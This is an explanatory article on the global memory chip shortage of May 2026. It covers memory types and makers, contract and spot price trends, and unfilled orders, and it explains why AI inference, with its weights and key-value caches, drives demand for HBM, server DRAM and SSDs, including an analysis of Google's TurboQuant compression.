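# The global memory chip shortage of May 2026 and the AI data centers behind it

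## Memory chips, who makes them and what happened by May 2026

In May 2026 the world was short of memory chips, the parts that hold data inside phones, computers and servers. The main cause was the construction of data centers for artificial intelligence, whose owners wanted more memory than the world's factories could make. The shortage affected the working memory called DRAM, the storage memory called NAND flash, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a form of DRAM made for AI processors. Memory makers gained a great deal. Hsu (2026), in *Deepening memory crunch widens gap between stock winners, losers*, reported for Bloomberg that Samsung and Micron had posted very strong results, and that contract prices had risen nearly 400% for DRAM and more than 600% for NAND since the end of September 2025. Companies that put memory into their own products, such as HP and Nintendo, faced higher costs and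 pressure on profits, and many raised their prices.

### What each kind of memory does

A processor holds very little data itself, so it gets nearly everything it works on from DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). DRAM is fast, but its data fades unless the chip keeps refreshing it, and is lost when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower but keeps its data without power. When someone opens a photo on a phone, the phone copies it from NAND into DRAM, where the processor can display or edit it. If the battery dies during the edit, the unsaved changes are lost, but the original photo is still in NAND.

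Phones use a low-voltage type of DRAM called LPDDR, which saves battery power. Their NAND usually comes in a single package with a controller, a small chip that corrects errors and spreads wear across the memory cells. Solid-state drives (SSDs), now the main storage in laptops, combine NAND and a controller in much the same way on a larger scale. An ordinary server, the kind that runs a website or a company's email, has far more of both DRAM and NAND than a phone. It holds the data it is working on in modules of DDR memory (the standard type of DRAM, now in its fifth generation, DDR5) and uses SSDs for storage.

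AI servers do most of their calculations on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar AI chips, which process data faster than DDR modules can supply it, so designers add HBM next to them. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking DRAM chips, often eight or twelve high, and connecting them with electrodes that run vertically through tiny holes in the silicon. The stack is close enough to the GPU to allow a very wide data path between them. The twelve-high samples of HBM4, the newest generation, that customers received in 2025 hold 36 gigabytes each, according to Micron's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025).

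AI servers still use the older layers of memory alongside HBM. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for the Korean memory maker's share sale on Nasdaq, describes three tiers. HBM sits beside the GPU, and DRAM modules sit beside the CPU, the general-purpose processor that schedules the work and prepares the data. SSDs at the bottom hold the datasets and the saved copies of a model in training. A company that installs AI servers therefore needs HBM, server DRAM and NAND together, which is partly why the shortage spread so widely. The sizes below come from SK hynix's product range.

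| Device | Memory for immediate work | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | LPDDR, 4 to 18 GB | NAND and controller in one package |
| Ordinary server | DDR4 or DDR5 modules, 16 to 256 GB each | SSDs, 480 GB to 122 TB each |
| AI server | HBM beside the AI processors; DDR5 or LPDDR modules beside the CPU | SSDs, as in an ordinary server |

The industry calls all DRAM other than HBM conventional (or traditional) DRAM. This includes DDR, LPDDR and GDDR, a fast type for graphics cards and game consoles. LPDDR used to be mainly phone memory, but Micron began volume production of an LPDDR module for servers in 2025. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket*, reported that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, also planned to use LPDDR, putting it in competition with Apple and every Android phone maker for the same chips.

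### Who makes memory and who buys it

Factories, called fabs, make memory chips on wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips. Micron's wafers are 300 millimetres across. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month. Micron's fabs generally run day and night, seven days a week, so the company cannot raise output by adding shifts, but it can get more bits from each wafer by making finer circuits or, in NAND, by stacking more layers of cells. SK hynix, for instance, has been moving its NAND production from 176 layers to 238 and 321.

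Bit supply is the total memory capacity that makers ship, and it can move differently from the price. In the second quarter of 2025, SK hynix sold over 70% more NAND bits than in the previous quarter, while its average NAND price fell by a high single-digit percentage.

Three companies make nearly all the world's DRAM: Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Fortune (2026) put their combined share at about 95% of production. Figures from the research firm IDC, cited by SK hynix, put it at more than 90% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, including HBM. Samsung is the largest memory maker overall, while SK hynix leads in HBM, with 56.4% of revenue according to IDC. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies SK hynix as Nvidia's main supplier.

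NAND is slightly less concentrated. The same three companies compete with Kioxia, a Japanese firm that was formerly Toshiba's memory business, and Sandisk of the United States. Five companies took more than 90% of NAND revenue in early 2026. China has its own producers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) in DRAM and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) in NAND. Micron, which competes with both, counts them among the state-owned or state-affiliated firms whose heavy investment could eventually cause a glut.

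Memory chips reach their users by several routes. Module makers such as Adata and TeamGroup in Taiwan buy finished chips and assemble them into memory sticks and SSDs. They have little influence over how many chips the memory makers allot them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Record-high pricing pushes SSD and memory makers to borrow $880 million* (2026). Large makers of phones, computers and consoles can buy directly from the memory makers. Samsung makes memory chips and also uses them in its own phones.

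Hyperscalers are the few companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. They too can buy server memory directly, but they mostly get HBM inside AI processors. Nvidia or another processor designer buys the HBM from the memory maker and sells it as part of the finished processor.

A few customers account for much of memory makers' revenue. Micron's ten largest customers provided about half of its revenue in each of its last three fiscal years, and two customers provided 27% of SK hynix's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Sales had also begun to shift toward data centers before the shortage became acute. In the fiscal year that ended in August 2025, revenue at the Micron unit that sells memory to hyperscalers and HBM to all data centers rose from $3.8 billion to $13.5 billion, overtaking the phone and PC unit's $11.9 billion.

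### Contract prices and spot prices

Memory chips are sold at contract prices and spot prices. A large buyer negotiates a contract price with a memory maker, usually for a quarter, and it normally holds until the next round of talks. A spot price is what a chip sells for on the open market for immediate delivery, and it can change from day to day. Two companies can therefore pay very different amounts for the same chip in the same week, so a headline about "memory prices" is hard to interpret without knowing which price it refers to.

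Many of the figures in 2026 press reports are estimates of contract prices by TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm. The contracts are private, and buyers and sellers may still be negotiating a quarter's prices well into that quarter. Tom's Hardware reported that in early May 2026 TrendForce raised its estimate of phone DRAM prices for the April to June quarter while Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were still finishing talks with customers.

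Long-term agreements (contracts that secure supply for a year or more) often did not protect buyers from all this. Micron said in its 2025 annual report that customers were generally reluctant to commit to fixed prices for long periods because industry conditions were so volatile, and that its long-term agreements left price and quantity open to periodic negotiation. SK hynix likewise settles specific quantities and prices at the time of purchase. For most of the industry's history this made sense for buyers, because the price of a bit of memory tended to fall and a customer who fixed a price would often have overpaid. In a shortage, though, the same terms let the memory maker ask for a higher price every quarter.

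HBM was at least partly an exception. JPMorgan strategists quoted by Hsu said its supply was committed under multi-quarter agreements on both price and volume.

### From the slump of 2022–23 to May 2026

The memory business goes through booms and slumps. Demand was strong in 2021 and the first half of 2022, but prices began to fall in the third quarter of 2022, when the industry had more chips than it could sell. High inflation had weakened demand for personal computers and smartphones, according to Reuters' *Micron joins $1 trillion club as AI race powers memory chip boom* (2026). Memory makers cut production, and SK hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023, about $7 billion at that year's average exchange rate.

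The recovery was uneven. SK hynix's average DRAM price rose in every quarter from the spring of 2023 to the end of 2024, though part of the rise probably reflects a shift towards HBM, a more expensive product included in the average. NAND prices began to recover later, in the last quarter of 2023, and SK hynix's average NAND price then fell for three quarters in a row, from late 2024 to the middle of 2025. For memory as a whole, 2024 seems too early a start date for the shortage, because it is hard to call NAND scarce while its price was falling, by around 20% in the first quarter of 2025 alone. Some accounts use that date because AI companies' demand for HBM was already growing fast.

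The general surge in memory prices came in the second half of 2025. According to SK hynix, conventional DRAM prices rebounded in the third quarter and NAND recovered strongly in the fourth, although the company's own NAND prices had started to rise slightly earlier. In October, Chiang reported in *Micron warns DRAM market tightness to worsen through 2026* that Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, forecast a widening gap between supply and demand over the coming year.

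Micron (2025) announced on 3 December that it would drop Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory sticks and SSDs to the public for 29 years. Sadana said that AI-driven growth in data centers had caused a surge in demand, and that Micron wanted to improve supply to its larger, strategic customers in faster-growing markets. The company said it would keep shipping Crucial products until the end of February 2026 and honour warranties after that. It continued to sell Micron-branded products to businesses.

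The shortage continued into 2026. On 16 January Micron broke ground on a $100 billion production site near Syracuse, New York. Its head of operations, Manish Bhatia, afterwards called the shortage "really unprecedented" in an interview for Bloomberg's *Micron Says AI-Driven Memory Crunch Is 'Unprecedented'* (2026), and repeated the company's view that it would last beyond the end of the year. In early March Simon Chen, the chairman of Adata, told the Taipei Times (2026) that it was now a seller's market. He said NAND makers' inventories had fallen to a record low of three to five weeks' supply. Micron reported record quarterly revenue later that month, and in April Samsung announced a steep rise in the profit of its chip business.

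Four events in May 2026 drew particular attention:

- 13 May: Bloomberg published Hsu's report on the widening gap between memory makers and the companies that buy from them.
- About 18 May: the Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, published an interview with Sadana about the shortage.
- By 19 May: Taiwan's Commercial Times reported that module makers were raising more than NT$28 billion (about $880 million) to buy chips, a story that TechSpot and others carried in English.
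- 26 May: Micron's market value briefly passed $1 trillion for the first time, as Nishant and Chauhan reported for Reuters.

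## What counts as a shortage, and how far prices rose

In a shortage, buyers who are willing to pay the going price still cannot get what they order. The most direct evidence of a memory shortage in May 2026 is therefore unfilled orders. Price rises are indirect evidence, because memory could have become five times more expensive while everyone willing to pay the new price received everything they ordered.

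This definition counts only unfilled orders, so it leaves out companies that were hurt by high prices and ordered less. By the spring of 2026, the memory in some cheap consumer products cost more than the products sold for, and their makers had begun to buy a little less of it, according to a TrendForce survey reprinted in EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026).

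### Why higher prices did not end the shortage

A contract price usually holds for the whole quarter, so it can't rise when a large buyer's needs grow a few weeks in. The memory maker then has to ration chips among its customers.

In principle, a memory maker could raise its price enough at the next round of talks to bring orders down to what it can supply. That price is hard to find while demand is still growing, and makers did not always try to reach it in one step. TrendForce reported in mid-May that in talks over phone memory for the second quarter of 2026, Samsung pushed for a steep increase at once, while SK hynix initially asked for a smaller one (*Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production*, 2026).

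Multi-year contracts later held some prices down as well. Several American cloud companies had signed agreements that limited how far suppliers could raise prices, according to DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), published in July by TrendForce's price-tracking service. TrendForce estimated that price caps applied to nearly half of the volume purchased in the fourth quarter, the Taiwanese news site UDN (2026) reported. Price rises slowed in the second half of the year, but because caps covered so much of the volume, the slowdown is weak evidence that the shortage was easing.

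The gap between contract and spot prices is another sign of rationing. In May the average contract price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip was $20, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What Will Retail Investors Do With No Ammo Left* (2026). DRAMeXchange's *Daily Express DXI* (2026) listed the spot price of the same type of chip at $33.80 on 28 May. Few companies would pay 69% extra if they could get all they needed at $20. But trading was thin that day, and DDR4 is an old type that the large makers are phasing out, so the gap probably overstates how tight the wider market was. Demand was stronger for the newer DDR5, and TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026) described buyers raising their offers on 20 May because they had urgent orders.

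### How many orders went unfilled

Micron's Sadana told the Economic Times in May that aggregate demand was "very far above aggregate supply". He also called the excess demand historically high in an article from Singapore's investment agency (EDB Singapore, 2026), but neither statement includes a figure.

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told Bloomberg on 22 May that in many cases Micron could meet only about half to two thirds of its key customers' demand, as reported by Beren (2026), in *Micron's 50% Problem*. He had given the same range in an interview on 19 March, according to Value The Markets (2026), and in December 2025, according to a headline reposted by NewMaxx (2025), in *Micron outlines grim outlook for DRAM supply in first earnings call*. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), the script for that December call, does not contain the range but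 says the company was "unable to meet demand from our customers, across all market segments".

Micron repeated the range even as contract prices for conventional DRAM roughly tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If the range was accurate throughout, higher prices did little to bring orders into line with supply, so either demand was growing quickly or buyers cared much more about getting chips than about what they cost. The range may also have been a rounded talking point that Micron didn't recalculate each time. Samsung said it could fill 70% of DRAM orders, PC Gamer reported.

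Both companies sell memory and benefit if customers believe it is scarce, so accounts from other parts of the market matter. *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (Mochizuki, 2026) reports that Tesla, Apple and a dozen other large companies had signalled by mid-February that the DRAM shortage would constrain production. As early as November 2025, Tobey Gonnerman, who runs the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide, told Reuters that many of the largest server makers and data center builders had accepted they would not get nearly enough product, despite the "extreme" premiums being paid (Tech Wire Asia, 2025). His remarks describe a shortage in the strict sense, since those buyers could not get enough even at the higher prices.

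DRAM makers' average stocks also fell, from 13 to 17 weeks' supply in late 2024 to two to four weeks' in October 2025, according to TrendForce figures in a Reuters story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The makers could meet some of the extra demand from stock for a while, but by the end of 2025 they had little left.

### Contract prices, forecast and actual

TrendForce publishes a forecast before or early in each quarter and often revises it. Press reports sometimes quote these forecasts as results, so the table lists forecasts and results separately. Each figure is the change from the previous quarter.

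| Quarter | Conventional DRAM, forecast | Conventional DRAM, outcome | NAND, forecast | NAND, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2025 | – | +45–50% | – | +33–38% |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | +55–60% (5 January), raised to +90–95% (2 February) | +93–98% | +33–38%, raised to +55–60% | about +60% |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | +58–63% (31 March) | roughly as forecast, judging by revenue | +70–75% | roughly as forecast, judging by revenue |

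The January forecasts in Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) were far too low. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) replaced them four weeks later, but even its DRAM figure was slightly low. The DRAM outcome comes from DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), published on 1 June, and the NAND figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* (2026). A separate tracker from the research firm Counterpoint also showed a surge, with memory prices rising 80 to 90% in the same quarter, according to FXStreet's *Memory crisis* (2026).

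TrendForce's public summaries for the second quarter report revenue but not the price rise, which has to be inferred from revenue and shipments. *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* (TrendForce, 2026) reports that DRAM revenue grew 59.5% to $154.73 billion while bit shipments grew only modestly. That revenue includes HBM, whose contract prices fell in 2026, so conventional DRAM prices must have risen by more than the average for all DRAM.

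Subtracting HBM revenue gives a rough estimate of how far conventional DRAM prices rose. In December Micron put the HBM market at about $35 billion in 2025 and expected it to grow by about 40% a year, which implies about $12 billion a quarter in 2026. Without that $12 billion, DRAM revenue rose 68%, from about $85 billion in the first quarter to $142 billion in the second. If shipments grew by 3 to 5%, conventional DRAM prices rose by 60 to 63%, which is within TrendForce's forecast. In October the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reported a second-quarter rise of about 80%, a figure TrendForce had taken from other reports. That is hard to reconcile with the revenue figures for conventional DRAM as a whole, though some products may well have risen that much.

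The NAND forecast also looks about right. TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026) reports that revenue at the five largest listed suppliers rose 77% to $68.87 billion. If prices rose 70 to 75%, as forecast, volume would have grown by 1 to 4%.

Prices kept rising after that, but more slowly. TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 13 to 18% in the third quarter and 10 to 15% in the fourth.

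### The rise since September 2025

Quarterly increases compound, so a rise of 93 to 98% followed by one of 58 to 63% makes a price 3.0 to 3.2 times what it was at the end of 2025. With the increase from the last quarter of 2025 included, conventional DRAM cost 4.4 to 4.8 times as much as in the summer of 2025, an increase of about 340 to 380%. This is close to the "nearly 400%" that Hsu reported on 13 May, although the second quarter was only half over and some of its prices were still under negotiation. Without the second-quarter increase, the total would have been under 200%.

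The average price buyers paid per bit probably rose somewhat less. DRAM revenue excluding HBM, estimated by the same rough method, was about 4.4 times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025, and part of that growth came from higher volume. One reason for the smaller rise is that new contract prices take time to reach every shipment. TrendForce put the rise in conventional contract prices at 45 to 50% for the last quarter of 2025, but average selling prices rose by only about 40% at Samsung, 25% at SK hynix and 17% at Micron (Evertiq, *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*, 2026). Micron had settled its contracts earlier than its Korean rivals, before the steepest increases, and SK hynix sold more HBM, whose price moves less.

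For NAND, TrendForce's figures for the three quarters compound to an increase of roughly 260 to 290%, well below the more than 600% that Hsu reported in Bloomberg. Hsu's article does not identify the price series, but one possible explanation is that it follows a single product. The contract price of an older 128-gigabit NAND chip used in memory cards and USB drives rose nearly 680%, from $3.12 in June 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Market Research Firm 'DRAMeXchange' Reports*, to $24.26 in April 2026, according to Jang's (2026) *PC DRAM Prices, Which Had Slowed, Are Rising Again*. Suppliers had been moving capacity from such chips to newer, denser ones, so the old type became especially scarce. TrendForce's lower figure seems the better guide to the NAND market as a whole.

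The same caution applies to the DDR4 chip mentioned above, because much of its twelvefold price rise reflects the withdrawal of an old product. Its contract price went from $1.65 in April 2025 to $13 in February 2026, stayed there in March, and then rose to $16 in April and $20 in May, the highest since DRAMeXchange's survey began in 2016.

### Price and volume in first-quarter revenue

DRAM revenue rose 81% in the first quarter of 2026, from $53.6 billion to $97 billion, almost entirely because prices rose. In February, TrendForce forecast that the average contract price of all DRAM, including HBM, would rise 80 to 85%. With price increases of that size, an 81% rise in revenue implies that the volume sold changed by between a rise of less than 1% and a fall of 2%. This is approximate because the price figure is a forecast, but customers paid about $43 billion more in the quarter for roughly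 the same amount of memory.

Samsung's DRAM revenue rose 93.4%, Micron's 81.6% and SK hynix's 62.5%. SK hynix gained least from the surge in conventional DRAM because it sold the largest proportion of HBM.

### Orders placed twice

Unfilled orders overstate a shortage if customers order more than they need. Suppose a PC maker needs 90 crates of memory and fears it will not get them. It orders 90 from each of three memory makers, and each sends 30. Each memory maker has filled only a third of the order, yet the PC maker has all 90 crates. A figure like Mehrotra's could therefore be accurate for Micron and still overstate the global shortage.

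Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, said in February 2026 that double booking had increased in every severe memory shortage he had seen. He compared it to travellers who find one airline full and book with another, so bookings grow faster than the number of people flying. Zhao also said middlemen were hoarding chips to resell, according to Thairath Online's *Memory Chip Market Enters Crisis Mode Amid Severe Shortage* (2026).

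By late January, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were asking customers to identify their end customers and disclose how much those customers had ordered, according to a Nikkei Asia story summarized in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). The memory makers had reason to check, since memory sales had fallen by almost a third by the end of 2022 in the last slump, as Tom's Hardware (2026) noted. Neither Zhao's remarks nor the report on the makers' checks included an estimate of the number of duplicate orders.

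Other evidence suggests that duplicate orders explain only part of the gap. In May, hyperscalers and PC makers were aggressively seeking long-term agreements with prepayments, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). Buyers can cancel spare orders cheaply, but they have little reason to prepay for chips they do not want. DRAM makers' inventories also remained at historic lows in the second quarter, so the chips were leaving their warehouses.

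Buying for stock adds real demand, but only temporarily. A company that raises its memory stock from six weeks' supply to twelve buys the extra chips once, and its orders drop when it reaches the new level. PC makers built up SSD inventories aggressively in the first half of 2026, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and by July they were resisting further price increases. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) reported that buyers of phone DRAM had 12 to 14 weeks' supply in the third quarter and were in less of a hurry to buy.

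Supply changed most for phone storage, which TrendForce in March had called the tightest of all NAND products. By July it was relatively abundant, because phone makers had done most of their buying for the year and high prices were hurting sales. Some of the unmet demand for phone storage in the spring came from companies buying early.

Server memory stayed short for longer. After the big American cloud companies finished negotiating their long-term agreements, they ordered even more server DRAM in the third quarter, and TrendForce expected supply to fall short again in the fourth. Some of these orders were for stock, since TrendForce had forecast in July that server buyers would add to their inventories in the second half of the year.

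## Why AI servers need so much memory

Server memory remained scarce after phone storage had become plentiful, partly because of how AI models use memory. A large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) needs memory for its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. When answering questions, it also needs memory for the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with every word of the conversation. A company needs enough memory for the weights to run the model at all. The additional memory it needs depends on how many people use the model at once and how long their conversations are.

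### Weights and the key-value cache

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, it does a long series of multiplications, layer by layer, using its weights. The weights are the same for every user, so one copy can serve many conversations at once.

The cache comes from a step called attention, which relates each token to the text before it. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token. The first, the key, determines how relevant that token is to the one the model is working on. The second, the value, holds the information that the token contributes. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model computes them once and stores them in the cache. Otherwise it would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

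Each conversation has its own cache, except for any opening text it shares with other conversations. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that the cache covers the user's text as well as the answer. Someone who uploads a long contract and asks one short question fills far more of it than someone who only asks the question. Reasoning models add to the cache because they write a long series of "thoughts" before they answer.

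### The memory that one model needs

Many models use grouped-query attention, a design in which several attention calculations share the same keys and values. For these models, the size of the cache in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Key-value heads are the separate sets of keys and values in each layer, and the head dimension is the number of entries in each key or value.

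MiniMax-M2, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax whose weights anyone can download, makes a convenient example. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), it has 62 layers and 8 key-value heads, which 48 attention heads share. Its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, gives a head dimension of 128. If each number takes up 2 bytes (16 bits), the cache for one token is:

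2 × 62 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 253,952 bytes

That is about a quarter of a megabyte per token, or 254 GB per million tokens. *MiniMax M2.7*, a guide to running a later version with the same design in the program vLLM, gives a similar figure of 240 GB per million. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs 25 GB, about as much DRAM as two phones with 12 GB each. The cache takes up 50 GB at 196,608 tokens, the limit in the configuration file.

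The weights need much more memory. The model has 229.9 billion of them, and MiniMax distributes most in an 8-bit format, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, so they take up about 230 GB. M2 uses only 9.8 billion weights for any one token, because each layer contains 256 small networks called experts and uses eight of them per token. But the next token may need different experts, so operators normally keep them all in memory.

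Rubin, Nvidia's latest AI processor, has 288 GB of HBM. Loading M2's weights onto one Rubin GPU leaves 58 GB, enough for two conversations of 100,000 tokens. The table shows how many GPUs it takes to hold more conversations, with a single copy of the weights spread across them. It counts only memory capacity and leaves out the working space the software needs.

| Conversations of 100,000 tokens | Cache at 16 bits | GPUs needed | Cache at 8 bits | GPUs needed |
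|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 GB | 1 | 13 GB | 1 |
| 10 | 254 GB | 2 | 127 GB | 2 |
| 100 | 2.5 TB | 10 | 1.3 TB | 6 |
| 1,000 | 25 TB | 89 | 13 TB | 45 |

At 16 bits, nine long conversations are enough to make the cache as large as the model's weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, correctly describes the cache as rivaling the model in size. The cache for a thousand such conversations would not fit in the 20.7 TB of HBM in Nvidia's 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack. Most conversations are much shorter, though, and a conversation's cache only has to be in HBM while the model is working on that conversation.

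### Why reading speed matters as much as capacity

Ma and Patterson divide answering into two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes all the user's text together. The processor can apply each weight it reads to many tokens, so the limit is often how fast it can calculate. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The processor has to read the active weights and the cache from memory again for every token (Matsuoka, 2026, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*).

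In a short conversation, running M2 requires reading about 9.8 GB from memory per token. A Rubin GPU can read 19.2 TB per second, so this takes about half a millisecond. The arithmetic requires roughly two operations per weight, or 20 billion in all, which takes about one microsecond at the chip's rated 8-bit speed. The processor therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

Operators reduce the waste by generating tokens for many conversations together, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. This does not help with the caches, because each conversation has its own. Reading all 288 GB of a Rubin GPU's memory takes 15 milliseconds. If that memory is full of weights and active caches, the GPU must read all of it each time it generates a token for every conversation, so no conversation can get more than about 67 tokens per second, however fast the chip calculates.

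AI companies pay for HBM, even though ordinary DRAM would give them the same capacity, because processors can read data from HBM much faster. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, one HBM4 stack delivers 1,638 GB per second, while one DDR5 module delivers 51 GB per second. Processor speed has also grown faster than memory speed for years. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read data, rose 17-fold.

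### From training to inference

Training a model takes weeks and a great deal of memory. Inference, which is running the trained model for its users, continues for as long as people use it and needs more memory as their number grows. Ma and Patterson cite projections that annual sales of inference chips will grow four- to sixfold over five to eight years. TrendForce's *Micron Says AI Still in Early Stage* (2026) reports that Micron's Mehrotra expected inference to increase the demand for tokens, and with it the need for larger and faster memory.

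Micron has a stake in that forecast, but GPU rental prices also suggested heavy use. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) reported in March that on-demand rental prices were still rising, even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. They had asked every smaller AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster, and none had one available. They attributed the demand to better models and to agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps.

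Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, up to 15 times as many according to Nvidia, which sells the hardware. According to SemiAnalysis, MiniMax reported that M2.5, an updated M2, used an average of 3.52 million tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a test made up of real software problems. That is about 18 times the model's limit for a single conversation, so the tokens cannot all have been in the cache together. But each step had to pass through memory, and a task took the agent an average of 23 minutes.

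### How demand spread to server DRAM and SSDs

More inference raised demand for HBM because companies bought more accelerators and each accelerator held more of it. According to Chiam and colleagues, HBM per GPU rose by 50% between Nvidia's original Blackwell chip and Rubin. The memory attached to each CPU in Nvidia's systems tripled, from 512 GB for Grace to 1,536 GB for its successor, Vera. This memory is LPDDR5X, which phones also use. A full Vera Rubin rack holds up to 54 TB of it, over two and a half times as much as its HBM and as much as about 4,500 phones with 12 GB each.

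Roytburg reported in May, without giving a source, that an AI server needs eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional server. The figure is plausible, but the ratio depends on what counts as a server. Nvidia's basic unit of one Vera CPU and two Rubin GPUs has up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X and 576 GB of HBM, about 2.1 TB in total. That is about eight times the 256 GB in an ordinary server with eight 32 GB modules, though many ordinary servers have more memory.

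Demand for general-purpose servers was growing too. When an agent runs a program or tests code, it usually uses a CPU with ordinary DRAM. In one of MiniMax's tests, each agent had a virtual computer with 16 GB of memory, so a hundred agents at once would need 1.6 TB on top of the model's HBM. Some training now works similarly. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and MiniMax trained M2.5 in hundreds of thousands of practice environments. Chiam and colleagues expected this kind of work to raise the number of CPUs per GPU. They also expected cloud companies and other businesses to begin replacing ageing servers, which would have increased DRAM demand even without agents.

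Server DRAM also stores caches that do not fit in HBM. While a user reads an answer or an agent waits for a program to finish, the operator can delete the conversation's cache or move it somewhere cheaper. If the operator deletes it, the model has to process the whole conversation again before it can continue. AMD's *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache* describes software that copies caches to the CPU's DRAM and back, because long agent conversations overflow HBM even after compression.

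SSDs are the next step down. A 122 TB drive, the largest in SK hynix's range, could hold about 4,800 of the 25 GB caches in the example. But a flash card that reads 4 GB per second, the speed in Ma and Patterson's comparison, would take about six seconds to return one. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so it suits paused conversations better than active ones. Nvidia announced a new storage platform alongside Vera Rubin, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported. It is hard to tell how much of the 2026 demand for data center SSDs came from caches, because the drives have many other uses, such as storing the document collections that AI systems search.

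### TurboQuant and the fall in memory shares

If companies could run the same models with much less memory, demand might fall far enough to end the shortage. Investors worried about this in March 2026, after Google publicised a compression method called TurboQuant. A 24 March post on Google's research blog, *TurboQuant* (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026), said the method could shrink the key-value cache at least sixfold, to 3 bits per number, without loss of accuracy. The post also reported that one step of the attention calculation ran up to eight times faster.

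TurboQuant rounds the numbers that make up each key and value. It first rotates each key or value at random, which spreads unusually large numbers across the whole list. The numbers then follow a predictable pattern, so the method can round them to a few preset levels with little error. A final bit per number corrects a bias that the rounding introduces.

Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues had published the method almost a year earlier in *TurboQuant* (2025). Their results were slightly more modest, with no loss of quality at 3.5 bits and a small loss at 2.5. They tested cache compression on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of M2's size.

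Micron and Sandisk shares fell on 25 March. The next day, SK hynix fell by as much as 6.4% and Kioxia fell 6.4%, according to Schussler's Bloomberg report, *Google breakthrough spurs chip selloff despite analyst doubt*. Kioxia's shares had risen 700% since the end of August, so some investors may simply have been taking profits.

Google's algorithm made one step of inference eight times faster than with 32-bit numbers, though 16 bits was the usual format, and it reduced only the cache to a sixth of its size. Some commentary overstated these results. Shawn Kim, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, wrote that the algorithm made inference eight times faster with a sixth of the memory. For M2 with a single conversation of 100,000 tokens, the smaller cache would reduce total memory from 255 GB to 234 GB, or 8%. A busy server could save much more, since a hundred such conversations would need about 0.65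 TB instead of 2.8 TB. Operators who already stored the cache at 8 bits would save less.

JPMorgan's trading desk answered with the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century argument that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it. If inference becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that memory demand rises. But if each conversation needs half as much memory, use has to more than double before total demand goes up.

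Andrew Jackson of Ortus Advisors argued more simply that the news might make little difference because supply was so short. This seems the stronger reply for 2026. Even key customers could not get all the memory they ordered, so a company that freed some through compression probably had other uses for it.

### What later evidence shows

In tests on larger models, the most aggressive compression reduced accuracy. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, by Kurtić, Goin and Marques, tested the method on four models, including MiniMax-M2.7. With 3-bit keys, scores on difficult mathematics and coding tests fell by about 20 points for one smaller reasoning model and by up to 8 points for M2.7. The 4-bit version lost only 1 to 4 points on most tests and let a server hold up to 3.4 times as much cache. But all versions processed less text per second than an uncompressed cache, because the processor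 had to expand the compressed numbers before using them. Kurtić and colleagues recommended the existing 8-bit format for most purposes, since it doubled cache capacity with almost no loss of accuracy or speed.

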